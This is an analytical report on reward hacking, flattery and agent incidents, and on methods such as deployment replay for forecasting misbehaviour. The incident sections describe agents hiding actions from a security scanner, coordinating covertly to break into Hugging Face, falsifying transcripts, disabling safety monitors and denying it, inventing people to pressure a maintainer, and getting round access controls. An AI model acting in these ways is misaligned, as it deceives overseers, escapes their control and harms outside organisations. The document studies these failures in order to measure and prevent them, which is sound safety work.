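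Such tests could miss an exploit for two reasons. First, a model that emits broken calls only on tasks it would probably fail loses few points by doing so. Second, small changes can pass at every checkpoint and still add up. Suppose each checkpoint makes 0.5 per cent fewer edits than the last, and the tests detect only falls of 2 per cent or more. Every checkpoint passes, but after 20 of them, or about four days, editing has fallen by almost 10 per cent. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the trend.

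The broken calls depended on a data-handling rule that discarded invalid calls, so a simulation with the same rule could have produced the same exploit without real users. Cursor saw other odd habits emerge in simulated training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct them.

### When users expose gaming

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any step between the user's reaction and the reward. But they also claim that live training makes hacking harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will object if it isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve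 the model.

That last step is true but doesn't help much, since gaming is possible only where the reward fails to capture what users want. Cursor's own examples also support the claim less than one might expect. Programmers who received a broken call or a pointless question may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance didn't affect the reward, because Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls and had no edit to score when the model asked a question. Somebody watching a chart of editing noticed that it had fallen. Cursor doesn't say in its post how it discovered the broken calls.

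The claim is most convincing for code that visibly fails. A programmer who asks for a working login page and gets an error will notice within minutes, undo the edit and complain. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But if a fault shows up only under heavy traffic months later, the edit stays in the code and counts as a success until then.

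Longer tasks may weaken this protection. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge finished work rather than single edits. It will also be less specific. Cursor writes in its post on a later model, Composer 2.5, that one bad tool call is hard to discourage when a single reward covers a whole task, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A user may also be satisfied with the result and never see the step that went wrong.

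Flattery is a fault that users see and enjoy. HH did well in the A/B tests because it flattered users, and OpenAI later had to withdraw it for the same behaviour. Users' pleasure can hide a problem even when they write to the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an influx of emails to Altman and other leaders in March 2025, which was one of the first signs of trouble. The senders were not complaining, because they felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and believed it was revealing deep secrets of the cosmos to them.

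Yet users exposed HH within a weekend. The most vocal ones hated it and said so in public, and they differed from the A/B testers in a way that matters for Cursor's claim. A thumbs up records only whether one person liked one answer, and the company averages millions of them, so ten people who are pleased to be called geniuses outweigh one who is disgusted. In public, the disgusted person can explain what is wrong, and others can try the same question and get the same praise. Complaints therefore helped OpenAI find an exploit that its ratings had rewarded, but only because the flattery was crude enough to be funny. Fewer people would have criticized a model that flattered only those who wanted it.

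### How people rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gives some idea of how often people like the fault. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. For example, a conversation has severe potential for distorting beliefs if the model confirms a delusion or invents evidence.

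The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. By the rule of three, a sample of about 3,900 conversations has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Even a small A/B test would include some of these conversations, but it would count them as successes if the users gave them a thumbs up.

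Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions than to the average interaction. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't merely reflect users rating chats about relationships higher than chats about code.

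The ratings changed when there were signs that people had acted. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that they regretted it, and such conversations received ratings well below average. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the regret itself. False beliefs were the exception. Somebody who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to blame the chatbot that confirmed it, and people who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and even to have acted on it, still rated the conversation above average.

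These results confirm that a thumbs up can reward harmful agreement, but they do not show that Claude learned to agree for the sake of ratings. Anthropic points out that the users asked for verdicts and scripts, and that people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. A rating also covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common over the period, but the researchers could not determine why. Risky topics made up a growing share of the feedback, but such conversations also became more common within those topics.

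Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on human preferences, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, and the preference model chose among them. It chose disempowering replies about as often as random selection would have, so it was less biased than the users' raw ratings, although the grader that labelled the replies was noisy. If OpenAI's primary signal had been this neutral about flattery, even a small weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have made the combined reward favour the flattering answer.

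After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Ratings collected later would probably help with messages people regret sending, but not with false beliefs they still hold. It is also not safe to measure satisfaction by whether people return. Users of HH were more likely to come back each day, and Han and colleagues chose the heart as their reward partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week.

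## Incident reports on AI agents with real access

GPT-4o and Composer gamed their users' reactions. An agent with passwords and a network connection can also act on other people's systems, and in 2026 several organisations reported agents doing this without permission. Most of these incidents happened in tests, not in deployment, but they are still useful evidence because the agents had things that tests often lack, such as a live internet connection or days to work.

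### A long-running model in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the case nearest to a deployment-only exploit. It involved a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months before publication, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

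In one example, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to report the result only on Slack, but under the contest's rules, entrants are supposed to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

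The model made a plain error and then persisted too far, which is not specification gaming. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. This broke an explicit rule and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, did not raise any score. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub posting when they could not get out, so a similar mistake had no consequences. The missing feature was therefore a long horizon. The example is also not strictly limited to deployment, because it arose in an internal evaluation, although OpenAI presents it among the lessons of internal use.

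The second example is closer to specification gaming. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its actions from the scanner and continued. A copied solution would count as solving the problem even though the model hadn't solved it. This exploit needed both a long horizon and real access, since the private solutions had to be somewhere the model could try to reach.

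The model said openly, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was working around the scanner. Although it deceived the scanner, this was not strategic deception, because the user could learn of the workaround by reading the comments. The tests therefore probably missed this behavior because they didn't elicit it, rather than because the model hid it, and a developer might find it by reading what the model writes during real use. But the model was clearly able to disguise its actions, and its openness in one example doesn't show that it was open in the others.

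Shorter evaluations missed such conduct for at least two reasons. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, so evaluations designed for them did not need to run long and ended before the exploit could occur. The existing controls also judged one action at a time and did not measure the whole sequence, which OpenAI points out can lead to something nobody would approve even when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, which might help explain the GitHub posting, though the company doesn't make that connection.

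OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, and it made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The missed behaviour included attempts to enter other employees' computing sessions without good reason. The model also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a shared machine, but the command timed out. The low severity rating for that command seems to reflect the time-out rather than what the model tried to do.

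The replay is also limited because OpenAI gives no counts and could not reconstruct the tasks perfectly, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again. Old failures are also a poor guide to how the monitor would handle new ones. OpenAI nevertheless restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention. Without the number of sessions, readers cannot put an upper limit on the true rate. OpenAI uses the episode to argue more generally for releasing models in stages.

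### A test that reached Hugging Face

On 21 July, the day after that post, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not said in the post whether the long-running model was one of those involved.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these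 took part in the break-in.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. They could already work out flags without using the specified flaws, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a flag, because the benchmark's published paper described such a check. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting what they had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task.

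Submitting one of those flags would have been ordinary specification gaming, because it would have satisfied the scorer while giving OpenAI no information about the agent's skill. The attack on Hugging Face did not raise any score. It was over-persistence in pursuing an exploit aimed at a scorer that OpenAI was not using.

Hard tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI reports in its technical account that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning an agent was allowed, which in some runs went far beyond what OpenAI's customers can buy. The pattern resembles Matter's experiments, in which agents faked a software package when the honest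 set-up was impossible. But agents also work longest on tasks they can't solve, so these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

Cheating had appeared in training before the ExploitGym test. One agent that had to recreate a software library instead obtained the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. In the ExploitGym test, honest work then failed on many tasks.

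The agents were less open than the long-running model had been. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain falsified entries, all apparently small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned only about fooling the automated scorer, never people. The incident therefore falls outside strategic deception as defined here, but only narrowly, because human investigators read the same transcripts and a successful forgery would have misled them too.

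Nobody had deployed these agents on real work, but the incident shows some of what real access adds. The formula for the chance of missing an exploit assumes that runs are independent, and these were not. Of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined in, helped by what others had already found. A trial with 50 agents might never have produced a message board. The agents also relied on weaknesses in real systems that OpenAI did not know about, so it could not have copied them into a simulation. A sealed imitation of the internet might have shown the agents looking for a way in, but not how far they could get.

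The July test lacked safeguards that customers' products have, which partly reversed the usual gap between tests and deployment. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The July test therefore can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would do the same.

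### Two reports with a denominator

Neither OpenAI account gives a usable rate for deployment. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a clear count of runs. Agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so no agent had to break out of anything. AISI made 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

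| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

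The rate for Mythos 5 is 21 per cent of runs, but this is probably not the chance that a fresh run goes wrong. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so its run affected later runs that were meant to be separate. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by one agent. The other five models' 44 runs were all clean, which is compatible with a combined rate of up to about 7 per cent.

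The test setup was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with safety training needed that instruction. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain every case, since in other runs agents had everything they needed for the intended solution and still went after real targets.

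The open internet made the difference, especially the people on it, because the simulated network had no maintainer to persuade. The agent was over-persistent and ended up deceiving real people, so its conduct falls outside the kind of gaming considered here. AISI can't yet say when, or how far, the agent understood that its actions were real. A later review by Anthropic makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company reported on 23 October that Mythos 5 was very difficult to turn away from the attack, even after being told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

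The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its security evaluations in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes six runs in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left the connection open.

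In this case, a boundary that everyone believed was in place was missing. Most of the conduct was error, since a model told to attack a simulated network attacked what it took to be one. The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and kept going, which is over-persistence. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, and considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

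Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's 10 in 122 is about 1 in 12. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across runs of many evaluations, and in a large share of those runs the model may have had no reason to look outside. AISI also counted failed attempts, on one hard challenge with the internet open throughout. In the earlier notation, AISI set *f*, the share of runs with the necessary feature, close to 1, while Anthropic's *f* is unknown. A denominator is useful only if it counts the occasions when the exploit was possible, and neither of these denominators can be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

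### Incidents disclosed in October

In October, OpenAI reported that early that month, two agents doing coding jobs for its staff had switched off or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). One of them had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat program, and took this as permission to silence alerts to the security team. It looks like this agent gamed the instruction by following it literally in a way nobody could have wanted. The other agent denied what it had done, which was deception unless the denial was a mistake. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

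Anthropic disclosed a milder failure on 9 October. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police site. The police site marked the tip as spam, according to the Associated Press. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The same behaviour would have been harmless on a copy of the police site. The published accounts mention no score that a completed form would have raised, so this is better described as a task design error than as gaming.

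The same month, OpenAI added four incidents from June to its public list. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical and found or disclosed them only months later. In one of the critical cases, a model denied access to hospital data on a government website kept trying until it got round the controls. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. This is a simple unmeasured exploit, because a grader that mainly checks the answer can reward a model for obtaining it improperly.

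### What the reports leave out

Incident reports probably over-represent conduct that sets off security alarms. AISI began its investigation after a security alert about unusual network traffic, and Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in. Most specification gaming, such as that of the support assistant that tires out its customers, would not set off an alarm.

Even for security breaches, the published cases are a small part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected their systems, and it was still reviewing episodes. Most reports also omit the total number of sessions. Nineteen incidents on a company's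 list could mean a serious problem or a negligible one, depending on how many millions of sessions they came from and how many of those somebody checked.

Developers also decide for themselves what to look for, how severe an incident was, and whether to blame the model or the set-up. The Associated Press notes that critics of the industry attribute many of these events to the companies' own security lapses. The same facts can fit either a dangerously persistent model or a badly isolated network, and a company may have reasons to prefer one explanation.

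The Decoder reports that METR has argued for independent investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies address its causes. The METR and Redwood study of the Hugging Face incident is a partial example. The investigators took no payment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information, and the agreed scope left out the questions about training and remedies. Six days on site was too short to read some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

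## Forecasting misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Incident reports are written after the harm and seldom show how often a model misbehaves. In June 2026, OpenAI announced deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with an unreleased model to try to estimate that rate before release. Williams and colleagues describe the five-step method in a 2026 OpenAI paper, which is separate from the 2024 experiment on gullible users.

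1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model, *Y*. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model, *X*, writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
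4. The developer fixes a grader for each kind of misbehaviour (here, a language model with written instructions) and counts the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast, *r*(*X* → *Y*).
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on live conversations with *X* and compares the forecast with the real rate, *r*(*X*).

The company with the support assistant could replay last month's tickets with its new assistant. Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a customer would give up and leave. But some of the saved openings would already contain two requests for the same screenshot, and the company could count how often the new assistant asks a third time.

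Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful or disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include inventing facts and lying about what a tool returned.

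### How well the forecasts did

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of difficult prompts from past conversations in which a model had misbehaved. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three changes of model, the live rate for one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7.

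Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction of change. Among the 14 smaller changes, the replay predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so the replay's advantage is limited to large changes. None of the nine categories in this comparison is specification gaming. Across all the tracked categories, which include some forms of gaming, the replay predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes, but there was no other test to compare it with.

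Replaying conversations also forecasts how often a misbehaviour will occur. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The worst errors are roughly ten times larger.

Assuming that the rates won't change takes much less work than a replay. For GPT-5.4, the replay came closer than this no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most, but dividing the categories this way favours the replay, because the no-change forecast is always off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A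 developer also can't know before release which categories will be in that group.

The timing weakens the result further. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The April forecasts beat the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes and don't treat it as confirmed.

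The forecast and the live measurement also use the same grader. If it detects only one exploit in five, both figures will be a fifth of the true rate, and they will still agree. Agreement therefore shows that the replay resembles live traffic, but not that either figure is correct. Each grader also judged only the last reply in a conversation, so both figures could miss a harm that builds up over several replies.

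Six of the GPT-5.4 categories are close to specification gaming, because the model only seems to have done the work or avoids doing it. The table gives the number of flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
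| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claiming to have finished the task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, where it came within 5 per cent of a live rate that had more than tripled. It also predicted a fall in how often GPT-5.4 would ask for needless confirmation, a habit that Cursor's Composer picked up from live training. But for invented facts and calculator hacking, the forecast rates were lower than the previous model's live rates, whereas the actual rates were higher.

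### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had run a search. For instance, if a user asked for 18 per cent of 2,350, the model would send the calculation to the browser and treat the result, which may well be right, as something it had looked up.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that GPT-5.1 had learned to invoke search superficially, which OpenAI classes as reward hacking. This probably happened because a training fault rewarded the model for using the web tool whether or not it looked anything up. If so, tool use was a proxy for the intended goal of an answer based on evidence.

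The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, at the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI was not tracking it at the time. In this report's terms, the exploit was unmeasured, because anyone could have tested for it before release by asking GPT-5.1 to do some arithmetic and reading what it did with its tools.

Williams and colleagues later had GPT-5.1 answer openings from conversations with GPT-5 and ran their automated auditor on the results. The auditor flagged calculator hacking, so the method would have revealed it before release. The old conversations only had to contain the kind of request that triggers the exploit, not the exploit itself. The method's advantage over a fixed list of tests is that nobody had to think of calculator hacking first.

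It is also the only such success so far. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, and it was fairly common. By then, the team knew there was something to find. An auditor that catches a common exploit in hindsight may still miss a rare or subtle one.

For GPT-5.4, the auditor searched about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assume that the auditor finds anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption again comes mainly from calculator hacking.

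The GPT-5.4 forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20. The replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the exploit had nearly disappeared, when its rate had tripled since GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far a developer can rely on the method in its current form.

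### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because users bring the new model different requests, or because the replay environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live traffic. The whole error is then a product of two ratios:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

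The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed traffic, because only the source of the openings changes. The second measures the effect of the environment, because it compares a replay of GPT-5.4's traffic with the traffic itself. These effects can partly cancel. If changed traffic raised a forecast by 50% and the environment then halved it, the forecast would be only 25% too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, this means that the environment alone made the forecast at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that the replay ran GPT-5.4 through different software from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this. They haven't yet published forecasts for a later ChatGPT release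 that would show how much the fix helped.

Changed traffic had only a small effect, and users did not behave very differently with the new model. This is encouraging, because performative prediction could have made the old openings a poor guide. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and the live sample covers only two weeks, starting a week after release. It would hardly capture people who slowly come to rely on a model, or who discover over months which requests it will comply with.

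Traffic also changes while a model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, partly because the models' standing instructions were updated. Williams and colleagues sampled conversation openings from a long period, but now think the most recent weeks would have worked better.

### Simulating an agent's tools

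The environment matters most for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and servers that have changed since the original session. A developer can't rebuild all of these exactly, and can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools by writing the result of each command the agent issued. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4, replaying the last turn of each with GPT-5.5. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If a command needed no outside resources, the simulator could run it on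 the copied code and return the real result.

The original session is useful partly because it records what went wrong, such as a service that failed to respond. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, and in the earlier experiments agents likewise broke more constraints after more errors. A simulator that always returned tidy results would remove one of the conditions an exploit needs.

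To measure realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all the extra help. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

That is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were both built on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might detect more. A realistic session also does not guarantee a realistic rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic has published a related test with an automated auditor, an AI agent that invents scenarios to see how another model behaves. In tests for reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised its realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, but did not significantly change how often models hacked.

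When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real rates. The replay with GPT-5.5 predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but neither the paper nor the announcement compares that prediction with how GPT-5.5 later behaved.

Realism also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of replayed ChatGPT conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones as evaluations, but it almost always recognised conventional tests. Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour, though, so an artificial test can overstate a problem as well as hide it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about how they are being overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

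### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the main paper, tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which researchers collected by offering people free use of older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in live traffic.

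Forecasts based on the old WildChat conversations were more accurate than one might expect. In the main paper's test of three models, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Replaying WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in deployment. An outside auditor with access to the model could therefore have found that exploit without seeing any of OpenAI's traffic.

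The WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to settle a decision about a release. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, its errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. Such short conversations give a model little chance to misreport a long piece of work.

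Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders use that reasoning to judge whether the model knew a claim was false. Hiding it raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, as expected, because that behaviour consists of leaving something unsaid.

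Outsiders who run such a replay can't check the result because companies keep the live rates private. Sheahan and Carroll could measure the errors in forecasts based on WildChat only because they work at OpenAI, and they did so only for OpenAI's models. Nobody has shown that the errors would be the same for another company's chatbot, whose users may want different things.

### What a replay contains

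A replay is good at supplying two of the five features of real use that tests often lack. It includes real users, even strange ones no tester would have invented, and the real mix of tasks, at least as it stood under the previous model. A replay would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if the auditor or a grader counted flattery as misbehaviour.

The sample is still incomplete, because Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files and all conversations from business customers, API users, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. An exploit that needs a long spreadsheet from an accounts department would not have appeared in these replays.

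Replays reproduce real tools and permissions only as far as the simulator can imitate them. There is no particular reason to expect a language model simulating a server to reproduce the unknown weaknesses that let agents into Hugging Face.

Replay also captures long tasks only partly. A saved opening can include a long history, but the old model produced that history. The simulator's record of the original session becomes less useful once the new model acts differently, and the two sessions can diverge further the longer the task runs. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour trying to get past a restriction that had stopped its predecessors. The predecessors' sessions contained no record of such an effort, so a simulator would have had to make up most of that hour.

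Replay is weakest at capturing live feedback, because a user in a saved conversation can't react to the new reply, give up on it, or return the next day wanting more of the same. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This suggests that a single reply is enough to estimate the misbehaviour they track, but their graders looked only at single replies.

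A developer that trains on live users' reactions could still replay the same conversation openings with every new version. This could show a habit such as Composer's needless questions becoming more common, though it would not predict how later rounds of training would change the model.

### Behaviour too rare to replay

OpenAI doesn't expect its replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. If 1 conversation in 10 million goes badly wrong, a replay of a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Two statistical methods are designed to estimate the rates of rarer failures from fewer samples.

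*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues, starts from the fact that a model's replies vary. A query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Each query therefore has a probability *p* of producing the unwanted behaviour, and this can be above zero even if nobody has seen it happen. Jones and colleagues estimate *p* for every query in a test and look at how it rises among the riskiest. They convert it to a score,

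*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

and rely on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the score of the riskiest query in *n* rises in a straight line with ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

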